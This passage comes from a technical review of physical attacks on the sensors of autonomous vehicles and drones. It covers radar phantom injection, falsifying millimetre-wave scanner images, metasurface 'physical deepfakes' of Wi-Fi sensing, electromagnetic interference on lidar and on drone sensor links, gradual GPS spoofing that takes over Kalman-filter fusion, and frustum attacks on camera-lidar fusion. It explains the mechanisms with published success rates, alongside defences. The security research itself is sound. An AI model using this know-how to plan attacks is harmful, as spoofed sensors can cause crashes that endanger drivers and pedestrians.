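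Hunt and colleagues tested the method mainly in simulations of realistic car radars. More than 90% of 500 attacked measurement cycles showed a phantom close to the intended position. In nine out of ten of these, the phantom was within 1.28 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended values. With the attacker 75 metres away, hiding cars worked well only beyond about 25 metres. Closer cars usually remained visible because their echoes were stronger than the attacker's signal. This limits the danger somewhat, since a car that disappears at 50 metres leaves more time to react than one that disappears at 10 metres.

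The team also built a working prototype. It operated far below the frequencies of car radars, because equipment for those frequencies would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the radar in the test could only separate objects at least about 6 metres apart. In 100 trials, 90% of the phantoms were within 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second of the target. A distance error of 9.67 metres is about two car lengths, enough to put a phantom on the wrong side of a real vehicle. The error was slightly smaller than a simulation of the same coarse equipment had predicted, which lends some support to the simulations of better equipment.

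For a road test, the team put the attacking device in the boot of one car and the radar in another. The first car drove away at 13 metres per second while the second followed at 4.5. During the attack, the radar lost the first car and reported a phantom approaching instead, and it detected the real car again only when the attack ended. In a stationary test, the team also varied the radar's timing at random, a defence that, according to the paper, no commercial car radar offered at the time. This disrupted the phantoms' positions, but a broader version of the jamming signal still hid the real car.

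Both teams measured the radar's output but did not connect the radar to a car's brakes, so it is unclear how often such a phantom would cause an emergency stop, particularly in a car that also has a camera.

A later survey, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), covers both attacks and describes a passive alternative, in which reflective or absorbent objects change what the radar detects without a transmitter. Hunt and colleagues note that patches of this kind can't change the phantom's position during an attack, and that the attacker has to design each one for a specific radar and place.

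### How a radar builds a picture

A radar with a small antenna shows a car as a few points. A larger antenna would show more detail but rarely fits. A synthetic aperture radar imitates a large antenna by moving a small one and combining the echoes it records at many positions. Aircraft and satellites map the ground this way, and similar systems at short range can find objects under clothing.

To calculate the brightness of a point *p* in the picture, the software asks what a reflector at that point would have produced. It knows the distance *R*<sub>n</sub>(*p*) from the antenna's *n*th position to the point, and therefore the phase that the echo should have. It removes this phase from each measurement *y*<sub>n</sub> and adds up the results:

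*I*(*p*) = |Σ *y*<sub>n</sub> · e<sup>−4π*i* *R*<sub>n</sub>(*p*)/*λ*</sup>|

If there is a reflector at *p*, all the terms point the same way and the sum is large. If not, they point in different directions and mostly cancel. The calculation is very sensitive to distance. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a 1-millimetre error changes the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the sign of a term.

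An attacker can add a false target to a radar image by coherent retransmission, which means returning the radar's signal with its phase intact apart from deliberate changes. For each antenna position, the attacker gives the signal the delay and phase that an echo from a chosen point *p* would have had. The returned signals then add up to a bright spot at *p*, where there is nothing. Several such spots can form the outline of an object.

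This takes much less power than noise does. Over *N* antenna positions, matching signals add up to *N* times the amplitude of one signal, while random ones reach only about √*N* times. In an idealised scan with 31,250 positions, noise would need 31,250 times the power to make one point equally bright, and it would also brighten the rest of the picture. To get this advantage, the attacker must know where the antenna is at each moment, to within a fraction of a wavelength.

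### Replacing the picture

In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (April 2026), Dorje, Madden and colleagues used this principle to replace whole images. They studied scanners like those that screen airport passengers. According to their review, only a few teams had previously attacked real FMCW radars, and all had worked with simple point-like targets instead of images.

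The researchers moved a small radar across a square of 25 by 25 centimetres, stopping at 31,250 positions, with an object about 23 centimetres away. A second radar next to the object transmitted the attack signal. The two radars were so difficult to synchronise that the team often needed many trials to get one usable recording. They therefore collected about 40,000 attack signals and simulated the attacks using the recorded data.

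The simulated attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and signal, and the echoes it receives. For each position, the attacker chooses the strength and phase of the false signal. The image software is a chain of calculations, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in either value would alter the picture. By repeatedly adjusting the values, the attacker gradually turns the picture into the desired one. The team tried to hide the object by aiming for an empty picture, and to replace it by aiming for a picture of another object.

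They tested five classical imaging algorithms, such as the sum above, and five that used neural networks to produce the picture. The table gives average results with no limit on the attacker's power. Similarity reaches 1 when two images are identical.

| Attack | Algorithms | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the attacker's image | Attack power relative to the scanner's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
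| Hiding the object | Classical | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Hiding the object | Learned | 0.18 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| Swapping the object | Classical | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Swapping the object | Learned | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The learned algorithms resisted the attacks better, which surprised the team. The gap widened when the team limited the attacker to a tenth of the scanner's power. In the hiding attack, images from the classical algorithms still resembled the attacker's empty picture (average similarity 0.74) far more than the true scene (0.19). Images from the learned algorithms were closer to the true scene (0.59) than to the empty picture (0.17).

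The comparison is not entirely fair, however. Three of the five learned models came from other researchers, who had trained them on simulated data, and these models did not work on real measurements, so the difference may partly reflect the data. Calculating a good attack may also be harder through a neural network than through a simple sum, in which case a better attack method would narrow the gap. The results are good evidence that an informed attacker can falsify this kind of image, but weaker evidence that neural networks make the imaging safer.

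### When the disguise spoils the echo

Other learned models interpret radar images rather than build them, for example by naming the vehicle in an image. Dorje and colleagues note that studies of such target recognisers typically change the pixels of a finished image. An attacker with a transmitter cannot access these pixels and has to send a radio signal whose effect survives all the processing before the recogniser. The success of a pixel attack is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work over the air.

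In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues examined this problem for a different kind of recogniser. In their scenario, an attacker is already sending false echoes to a military-style radar. A neural network in the radar identifies the type of jamming or deception from the raw signal so that the radar can respond. The attacker wants to add a small disturbance that makes the network choose the wrong type without weakening the false echoes.

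These two aims conflict because such a radar finds echoes by comparing the received signal with the transmitted pulse at every possible delay. A faithful copy of the pulse matches at one delay and produces a sharp spike, which the radar reports as a target. A disturbance that damages the copy lowers the spike and spreads its energy over other distances as noise. Xing and colleagues argue that carelessly designed adversarial noise would therefore weaken the phantom and raise the background enough to set off the radar's alarms. They derive this from how the processing works and give no measurements of a careless attack being caught.

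Their method calculates the disturbance in separate segments of the signal and averages over random shifts in timing, phase and noise, so that it does not depend on one exact recording. They tested it on nine neural networks, each of which identified more than 98% of the undisturbed signals. Disturbances calculated on one network caused errors in another in 67% of cases on average, compared with 57% for the best existing method. In their example, the false spike lost no measurable height.

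However, the background noise rose by 5.8 decibels, almost a fourfold increase in power. Xing and colleagues describe this as minor and within the tolerance of a normal detector. That is plausible, because the detector adjusts its threshold to the surrounding noise, but a radar that keeps a record of its usual noise level might detect the change. The experiment was entirely simulated, using ten artificial types of jamming, and the team has yet to transmit the signals over the air.

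### Physical deepfakes

In November 2026, Kortz and colleagues tried to deceive indoor Wi-Fi sensing at the measurement level by reproducing the entire signal of a recorded event, which they call a physical deepfake. Wi-Fi sensing detects movement from changes in how radio waves travel between two devices. The principle is similar to radar, since a moving body reflects the waves in both cases.

Their tool was a metasurface, a flat panel of 36 by 25 centimetres with 256 small reflectors. Each reflector can switch between two states that reflect the wave with opposite phase. The panel changes how existing Wi-Fi signals bounce around the room but sends no signal itself. The team recorded a real event, such as a person clapping, then trained a neural network to predict how the panel's settings affect the signal at the receiver. They used the network to search for the setting that best reproduced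 each moment of the recording, and played the settings back in order.

The deepfake is harder to detect than an earlier attack called RISiren, which switches a panel between two settings to imitate the frequency shifts of a moving person. RISiren's imitation of those shifts works, but it leaves a rectangular pattern in the raw signal that no natural movement produces. The deepfake followed the recorded event in both the frequency shifts and the raw signal.

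In the most realistic test of activity recognition, the attacker could not measure the signal at the victim's receiver. The team hid a second antenna in the room, at the mirror image of the receiver's position, and used the symmetry to work out the attack settings. The victim's classifier correctly identified 92% of genuine recordings of clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It assigned 58% of the deepfakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the team shuffled the moments within each deepfake, the rate fell to 19%, so the classifier was responding to the imitated movement.

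The classifier labelled many of the failed deepfakes as clapping or walking. Kortz and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the imitation, which resemble fast movement and mask slow activities such as sitting down. The success rate fell to 34% when the team prepared the attack in a replica of the set-up in a different room. In this setting, the attacker had to record their own repetitions of the activities instead of the same events as the victim, and the classifier recognised only 47% of these recordings even though they were genuine.

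The attack worked better when the attacker could observe the same data as the victim. Some Wi-Fi devices broadcast their signal measurements without encryption, and published methods estimate a person's breathing rate from these measurements. When the team imitated a person breathing ten times a minute, three such methods gave estimates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths per minute from the panel's reflections alone.

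Even indoors, an attacker has to get the panel installed near the devices, and moving furniture or people can make the prepared settings useless. The panel works only in the frequency band it was designed for. In laboratory tests, the imitation became harder as the sensor's own noise fell. It also became harder as the sensor compared more frequencies and antennas, because one panel setting had to match all of them at once.

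These obstacles would probably be greater on a road, because a car radar sweeps across a far wider band than the Wi-Fi link in the activity test. In another experiment, closer to a roadside attack, the team configured the panel to imitate the reflection of a particular metal object, without knowing anything about the sensor, and moved the panel along a 44-centimetre track. The panel's reflection stayed closer to that of the chosen object than to those of the two others tested. Someone could in principle place such a panel beside a road as a decoy, but the experiment used a narrow Wi-Fi band and laboratory antennas at short range.

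## Radio interference with lidar, motion sensors and satellite navigation

A lidar measures distance with light, but its receiver turns each returning pulse into a voltage, which radio interference can change. Interference can also corrupt a drone's motion readings on their way to the flight controller. Satellite navigation receivers are easier to interfere with than lidars or motion sensors because they rely on very faint radio signals, which an attacker can drown out or imitate.

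### Changing a lidar's echoes

A photodetector in the lidar converts the returning light into a small electrical pulse. An amplifier strengthens the pulse, a converter digitises it, and a processor takes the time of its peak as the arrival time. If interference gets into the wiring between the photodetector and the amplifier, it adds a ripple to the pulse and moves the peak. As in a radar, the timing error becomes a distance error. A shift of two-thirds of a nanosecond moves the measured point by 10 centimetres.

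In *EMI-LiDAR*, Bhupathiraju, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) examined this effect on the VLP-16, a spinning lidar common in research. The interference produced points even in an area without obstacles, where no laser pulse could return. With a pedestrian standing 2 metres away, it reduced the average overlap between the detected box and the true one from 0.56 to 0.37. It also created five to six false objects per frame in these static scenes.

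Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated larger effects. They extrapolated the measured trend to a signal 45 decibels stronger, about 30,000 times the power, and applied the distortions to a public collection of driving scenes. One detector then found 60% to 67% of the pedestrians, down from 81%. That is a modest loss for so much power, so shifting points seems an inefficient way to hide someone.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader attack than its forerunner, *EMI-LiDAR*. The team tested five commercial lidars, three with rotating parts and two with tiny moving mirrors. In the first round, the antenna was 30 centimetres away. They later tried to add false points to two of the five.

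| Effect | Cause | Lidars affected |
|---|---|---|
| Points shift by up to about 10 cm | A ripple moves the peak of the echo | 4 of 5 |
| Points disappear or move by more than 1 m | The receiver is overloaded, or a false internal reading triggers fault protection | 5 of 5 |
| The lidar switches off | A false reading of the rotation speed triggers fault protection | 2 of 5 |
| False points appear | Timed bursts imitate echoes | 2 of 2 |

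The small shifts again did little harm. In a simulation with random errors of up to 10 centimetres, five object detectors kept at least 92% of their accuracy. Adding points gave the attacker far more control. The team injected the outline of a pedestrian into both lidars, and more than 16,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with at most 3,000 in earlier laser attacks. A laser affects only the narrow angle its spot illuminates, whereas the radio waves reached the receiver throughout almost the whole rotation. However, the attacker had to detect the lidar's laser pulses and synchronise the radio bursts with them to control where the points appeared.

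Defences against laser attacks may not stop radio interference. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that varies its pulses unpredictably so it can recognise its own echoes and ignore an attacker's light. This fingerprint makes an echo hard to forge, but it can't recover an echo lost to interference. Three of the five lidars in *PhantomLiDAR* already encoded their pulses, and all three lost points. Jin and colleagues tried to inject points only into the two that did not, so the study doesn't show whether radio can forge an encoded echo.

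### Triggering the lidar's own fault protection

The most unusual part of *PhantomLiDAR* involves the sensors that monitor a lidar's temperature, supply voltage and motor, rather than the echoes. If the motor stalls while the laser keeps firing, the beam stays on one spot and may injure someone's eyes, so the lidar has to react to faults automatically. Patents from lidar and car manufacturers describe lidars that continue with reduced performance after a minor fault and may shut down after a serious one.

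Jin and colleagues used both levels. In the first case, interference with the VLP-16's temperature sensor made its reading swing between −200 °C and 150 °C, when it should have been about 40 °C. Some voltage readings also became abnormal. The lidar apparently registered a minor fault and marked some or all of its points as invalid, so objects vanished from the point cloud even though their echoes had arrived intact.

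In the second case, the interference affected the optical encoder, a sensor that tracks the motor's rotation. The reported speed fell from 600 revolutions per minute to 19. The lidar then switched itself off and, even after the interference ended, stayed off until someone restarted it.

The team could not look inside the lidar's software, so it inferred these steps. To distinguish false faults from an overloaded receiver, it slowly reduced the interference. An overloaded receiver should recover gradually, while fault protection should end abruptly once the reading returns to its permitted range. The team saw both patterns, at different frequencies. It also tested an encoder of the same type by itself and found that interference made it produce false output. This supports the explanation that a false speed reading caused the shutdown, though the paper says only that it "probably" did.

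A simple plausibility test would reject a temperature reading of −200 °C from a working lidar. The designer would still have to decide what the lidar should do next. If it ignores the reading, it may keep running with a real fault, and if it stops, the attacker has succeeded. The two lidars that switched off were older models, which suggests manufacturers have improved how newer ones handle serious faults.

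### Lidar attacks outdoors

Jin and colleagues also tested on campus roads whether they could hide a parked car from a VLP-16 lidar and a detector. The attack worked from every angle when the antenna was within 1.5 metres of the lidar, and from up to 5.5 metres when the antenna was almost in line with the parked car. At 1 metre, the antenna could be aimed 35 degrees too far to the side and still hide the car. Laser attacks have worked from more than 30 metres but need much more precise aim. The antenna had to be within 30 to 50 centimetres of a lidar to switch it off. An attacker might get that close while a vehicle waits at a red light.

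For the moving tests, the team drove the lidar at less than 10 kilometres per hour and tried to hide the attacker's car. When the attacker's car drove close to the lidar at a similar speed, the detector missed it in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%). When the attacker's car stood at the roadside while the car carrying the lidar turned, the detector missed it in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%), at distances of up to 4 metres. The frames came from only ten short drives, so the percentages measure how steady the effect was during those drives and are not a success rate for new attempts.

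The roadside attack would be much harder against a fast-moving car. Its range is 4 metres, so the attacker can cover at most 8 metres of road, which a car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses in about 0.6 seconds. An attacker driving alongside avoids this problem. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since equipment worth 168 dollars reproduced every effect on the VLP-16 except false points. The team did not test a commercial self-driving car, whose other sensors might still detect the hidden vehicle.

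### Motion sensors on drones

Earlier attacks on drones used sound to shake the tiny mechanical parts inside their motion sensors. Each sensor model required its own tone, and a cheap plastic cover could block the sound. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) instead attacked the digital link between the sensors and the flight controller.

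One common type of link uses one wire for data and another for a clock signal that tells the controller when to read each bit. Interference distorts both, so the controller reads bits at the wrong time or gets the wrong values. The team wrapped one component after another in aluminium foil and found that the controller's circuit board acted as the antenna, so the most effective frequency depended on the board and not on the sensor. The attack also corrupted readings from the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer at the same time, which left the controller with no reliable sensor to fall back on.

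The controller constantly compares the measured rotation with the desired one and changes the speed of the rotors to correct any difference. If a false reading shows a sharp roll to the left, the controller rolls a level drone to the right. In recordings from a real drone, the rotor commands became erratic within 0.025 seconds of the first false readings. In a simulation with the PX4 autopilot, two rotors went to full speed and the other two to their minimum. The drone tumbled from 5.61 metres and hit the ground in 1.07 seconds, about the same time as in free fall.

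Taking manual control would not have helped, because the pilot's commands pass through the same stabilising loop, which relies on the corrupted readings. One second is also hardly enough time to notice the problem.

In physical tests, the team mounted a self-built drone in a frame that let it hover and rotate but not fall, and attacked it from 0.44 and 2.4 metres. The rotors slowed or stopped, and the drone flipped over. Disrupting two commercial flight controllers took 47 and 98 times as much power as disrupting the hobbyist boards. One of the commercial controllers failed in a shielded chamber with the antenna half a metre away.

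No commercial drone flew freely during these tests. According to the project page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, safety and radio rules confined the strong transmitter to the chamber, which also blocked GPS. Without GPS, one drone could not hover, and the other needed at least 15 metres of height. Jang and colleagues estimated from antenna simulations that disabling a commercial drone from 100 metres would take hundreds of kilowatts. They present the method mainly as a defence against hostile drones, perhaps with the transmitter mounted on a military vehicle, and other uses seem unlikely at that range.

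### Jamming and gradual spoofing of satellite navigation

Jamming a satellite receiver takes far less power. Once the receiver has lost its position, the vehicle can continue for a while on its motion sensors, but small errors add up quickly. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration causes a position error of

*e* = *at*² / 2

after *t* seconds. An error of just 0.01 metres per second squared grows to 18 metres in a minute. Self-driving cars can limit this drift by matching their lidar data to a detailed map. A simple drone over open fields may have nothing comparable, and a jammer may also cut its control and video links.

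In a spoofing attack, the receiver continues to report a position. Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of 71 papers, that civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. The attacker transmits stronger imitations of these signals, and the receiver loses the satellites and locks on to the false signals. The attacker can then change the apparent distances to the satellites, or the satellite data in the signal, to produce a position of their choice.

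In what Zhang, Luo and colleagues call a carry-off attack, the false signals start in step with the genuine ones, gradually overpower them and only then drift away. The drift is slow because a sudden jump of 200 metres would reveal the attack. If the false position moves sideways by 10 centimetres every second, no single step stands out from the normal error of an ordinary receiver, but after half a minute the position is 3 metres off, almost the width of a lane. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) points out that each reading can look plausible while the mismatch with the vehicle's own motion sensors grows. Some spoofing detectors look for this mismatch.

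*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) distinguishes spoofing attacks that steer a car off its route turn by turn, make a stationary car appear to move, or make a moving car appear stationary. The last kind may cause an abrupt stop at a junction. To stay hidden, the attacker has to make the false route fit the real roads and the vehicle's movements. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that this often requires knowing where the vehicle is and where it is going.

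Satellite spoofing already happens outside the laboratory. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a year-long investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels. By 2020, researchers had also demonstrated spoofing on smartphones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars. Jang and colleagues warn that false satellite signals affect every receiver in the area, so they can mislead a passing car or drone that nobody has targeted. Such untargeted interference should be easier to detect than a carry-off attack because it doesn't follow a particular vehicle's movements.

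### When a false position takes over the fusion

Self-driving cars combine satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors, which many engineers expected to defeat spoofing. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption on the fusion software of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. It uses a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the car's position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

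*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *x* is the predicted position, *z* the measured one, and *P* and *R* are the variances that express how uncertain each of them is. The filter also discards a measurement as an outlier if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) exceeds a threshold, usually 3.84.

Suppose a satellite position has a standard error of 30 centimetres and the attacker shifts it by half a metre. If the prediction has a standard error of 10 centimetres, *K* is 0.1 and the estimate moves by only 5 centimetres. If the prediction is as uncertain as the measurement, *K* is 0.5 and the estimate moves by 25 centimetres. In the second case, the outlier test also accepts shifts of up to 83 centimetres instead of 62.

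Apollo used five lidar positions per second and only one from GPS, so the lidar positions normally correct such an error before the next satellite position arrives. But when the lidar positions are also uncertain, the error can persist and grow. Eventually the estimate is so far off that the correct lidar positions fail the outlier test. The filter then discards them, and the false signal determines the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

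The researchers first searched for the most damaging false positions in 10-second sections of a recorded drive. In 71% of the sections, even the best attack moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, so fusion did help. In 14%, the error exceeded 2 metres. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres, which shows that the weakness depends on ordinary imperfections in the sensors.

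An attacker cannot see when the filter is uncertain, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, starts with a small, constant sideways shift while the attacker follows the car. The car steers against any error it registers. When the attacker sees it drift in the opposite direction, the filter is vulnerable, and the attacker rapidly increases the shift. Baidu had released the fusion software only in compiled form, so the team found the weakness by comparing inputs with outputs.

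In tests on six recordings of real drives, the attack moved the car far enough to leave the road in at least 97% of cases and to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Each attempt was allowed up to two minutes, and the attack took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures assume the best attack settings for each recording; with settings worked out in advance, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The car's obstacle detection would not necessarily prevent an accident, because such systems use only the position estimate to determine whether the car is in its lane.

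Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more cautious. They think spoofing is accurate only to within metres in practice, and that the main difficulty is sustaining it without interruption. When Shen and colleagues added spoofing errors to their tests, the success rates changed by less than four percentage points. But the tests used recorded drives, and a real attacker would have to track the car precisely while keeping its receiver locked on to the false signals.

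The team informed 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported that 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. The researchers also advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars for now. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Luo and colleagues proposed using the lane markings seen by the camera to detect and correct the drift. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) continued the research on attacks in *The Ghost Navigator*, examining how the weakness depends on the car's motion, including fast cruising, pulling away from a standstill, and braking and accelerating through a turn.

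### How a false position reaches perception

A false position can also distort what the car detects around it, because the car moves while a spinning lidar completes each sweep. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a lidar that completes 20 sweeps per second. The car moves 1.5 metres during each sweep, so the software has to shift the points to where they would have been if the lidar had recorded them all at once. It calculates these shifts from the car's estimated trajectory, which depends partly on satellite navigation.

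If the trajectory contains an error *e*(*t*), a point recorded at time *t* ends up in the wrong place by

*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t*<sub>0</sub>)

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the reference time of the sweep. This simplified formula ignores errors in the car's orientation. It shows that a constant error cancels out, and that only an error that changes during the sweep can bend the shape of a car or a pedestrian.

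Li and colleagues calculated small changes in position and orientation that would disrupt a detector as much as possible. When they applied these changes to recorded lidar data, the detector missed eight of eleven vehicles in one example. The changes also worked against detectors other than the one used to calculate them.

It is doubtful that anyone could produce such changes by radio. A false position that drifts by 10 centimetres per second changes by only half a centimetre during one lidar sweep. The attack needs much faster changes, but a receiver like Apollo's reports a position only once per second, and the motion sensors are used to estimate it in between. Another objection, from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, is that the attacker would need the victim's current lidar data to calculate the changes.

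An attacker can also use a slow drift against some software that depends on position in simpler ways. Xu, Han and colleagues describe cars that use their position to work out where in the camera image the relevant traffic light should appear. With a false position, such a car may respond to the wrong light even though its camera is working properly. They also cite attacks on drones that are programmed not to fly in restricted areas. A false position inside such an area makes the drone land, even though its other sensors have no fault.

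## How a false reading passes through detection, fusion and planning

A detector's mistake in a single frame seldom changes what a vehicle does. Later stages compare the detection with data from other sensors, combine it with earlier frames and ignore it if it doesn't affect the vehicle's path. But the same stages can amplify an error that lasts for several frames and moves like a real road user.

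An attack that fools a detector may not endanger the vehicle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested attacks that alter the appearance of physical objects so that a detector misses them. The tests ran in a closed loop, in which the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next. None of the representative earlier attacks caused a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks designed to account for the rest of the driving system were significantly more effective. Most of the radio experiments described so far ended at the sensor or the detector, so their success rates do not show how often a vehicle would brake or crash.

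### From a detection to a manoeuvre

If interference makes a detector report a phantom car and fusion doesn't remove it, the phantom reaches the tracking stage, which links detections from successive frames and estimates how each object moves. A hypothetical tracker might accept a new object after three detections in a row and drop a known one after ten misses in a row. If the phantom appears in half of the frames at random, the chance that it appears in all three of any given three frames is 12.5%. If an attack hides a real car in 80% of the frames at random, the chance of ten misses in a row from a given frame is about 11%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative.

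Once the tracker has accepted a phantom, it helps the attacker by filling the gaps between the phantom's detections. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks on detectors harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

Prediction then extends each track into the future. If an object's position is wrong by *e* and its velocity by *v*, a simple prediction for a time *T* ahead is wrong by

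*E* = *e* + *vT*

If the detected position of a car in the next lane drifts 10 centimetres towards the victim's lane every tenth of a second, then after three steps the position is wrong by 0.3 metres and the velocity by 1 metre per second. The position predicted for three seconds later is wrong by 3.3 metres, which puts the car in the victim's lane. With a constant error of 0.3 metres, the predicted position would be wrong by only 0.3 metres, because the velocity would be correct.

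The planner brakes only if the predicted path conflicts with the car's own, and the controller carries out the command. Finally, the car's inertia limits how much a brief command can change its speed. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second lowers the speed by about 1 kilometre per hour, which passengers may hardly notice, while two seconds of the same braking lowers it by about 22 kilometres per hour.

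Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, measured how an error grows along this chain. They digitally added a camouflage pattern to cars in recorded driving scenes. The pattern stayed the same, but the car's detected position drifted as the victim's camera saw it from a changing angle. In the main test, the average displacement over three frames was 12, 29 and 52 centimetres. The predicted path was wrong by about 3 metres on average, and two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software issued hard-braking commands in 55% and 62% of cases. The paper's highest figure, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, which the team had also used to optimise the pattern.

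The steadiness of the drift mattered as well as its size. In tests with one detector, the team removed the part of the optimisation that made the displacement grow evenly. The final displacement fell by a quarter, from 68 to 51 centimetres. The rate of hard braking fell proportionally more, from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65% to 41.7% with the other. These results show how a driving system can amplify an error, but not that radio interference could produce such a regular drift. No real car braked during the experiment.

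### The System Error Propagation Graph

In their survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared attacks on different sensors by drawing the path of each type of error as a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes represent attacks, errors inside the system and physical consequences such as braking or a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition, such as "lidar dominates sensor fusion". An arrow can start from several nodes, for example when both the camera and the lidar have to miss an object.

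Each node has six attributes. Three of them explain most of the practical obstacles that the survey identifies:

| Attribute | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How well the attacker controls the error | Low: uncontrolled; medium: targeted but uncertain; high: exact and reliable |
| Continuity | How consistently the error appears | Low: in one frame; medium: in several frames, with gaps; high: in every frame |
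| Distance | How far from the vehicle the error has its effect | Close: demands an immediate response; medium: matters soon; far: no direct influence |

The other attributes describe the size of the error, whether the victim is moving and whether the error changes over time.

Rules determine how these values change along the path. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity. That limit would apply to the moving lidar test by Jin and colleagues, in which the detector missed the attacker's car in 87.2% of frames. Medium continuity is enough to mislead a tracker, which can then raise continuity to high by filling the gaps. Misleading prediction requires high continuity. The error must also change over time to mislead either tracking or prediction. A collision or hard braking requires a close error.

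Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often.

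### A phantom that is not yet in the way

In the survey's worked example, an attacker uses false lidar points to make a car brake hard. The direct method is to place a phantom vehicle immediately in front of the car, so that the detector reports an obstacle and the planner brakes. But a nearby object normally produces a dense cloud of points, which is difficult to imitate. Narrow spoofing angles and the varied pulses of newer lidars make it harder. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider phantoms closer than 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

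An attacker can instead create a phantom farther away that moves towards the car's path. This needs fewer points, but the phantom has to persist over many frames and move plausibly. The tracker estimates its velocity, the prediction stage projects its movement forward, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. In the graph, the distance changes from medium to close at the prediction stage, although the phantom is still some way off. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing lidar spoofing could achieve this. They base this on tracing the error through the graph, not on a vehicle test.

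The difference between the two methods also depends on speed. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 30 metres in 1.1 seconds, so even a stationary phantom at that distance would require immediate braking. The 5-metre figure is therefore most relevant to slow traffic. With both methods, the phantom must also remain after fusion with the camera data.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system compares their results. It can project a lidar box into the camera image and calculate its overlap with the camera's box:

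overlap = shared area / total area covered by the two boxes

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the system treats the boxes as the same object. In early fusion, the system combines the data before detection. For example, it can match each lidar point to a camera pixel and attach that pixel's visual features to the point. A single network then searches the combined data for objects. Some systems instead use the result from one sensor to guide the other, for example by searching for lidar points only in directions where the camera has detected something.

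A late-fusion system cannot safely discard every object reported by only one sensor, because it would also discard a real pedestrian whom the camera misses in the dark. An early-fusion network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, and one sensor may dominate in some situations. An attacker can corrupt the dominant sensor or try to make the false data agree with the other sensors.

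There is still little research on these attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and counted seven with attacks on fusion, three of which corrupt only one sensor. They also criticise papers that recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it stops the attack.

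### Hiding behind a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first confirmed that fusion helps. When they added false lidar points without regard to what the camera could see, some fusion algorithms accepted the resulting phantom objects less than 1% of the time.

The frustum attack exploits the fact that a box in a single camera's image gives an object's direction but not its distance. The object could be anywhere in a frustum, a region shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. The attacker places false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. The camera does see a car in that direction, so its data seem to support the false object.

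The size of the box in the image still limits the attack somewhat. An object's apparent width and height both shrink in proportion to its distance. In an idealised case with two cars of equal size, where the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one, the overlap is

overlap = (*d*<sub>near</sub> / *d*<sub>far</sub>)²

If the real car is 40 metres away and the threshold is 0.5, a phantom anywhere between about 28 and 57 metres would still match the camera's box. The comparison would reject a phantom at 10 metres but could accept one up to about 12 metres too near or 17 metres too far.

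All eight algorithms the team tested were vulnerable, including five that combined camera and lidar data. The attack could add a phantom object, hide the real car or shift its apparent position. The shift occurred in systems that allow only one lidar object for each camera box, because the phantom took the real car's place. The attacker needed to know roughly where the real car was but nothing about the algorithm. The attack needed no more than 200 false lidar points, and a random cluster worked about as well as the outline of a car.

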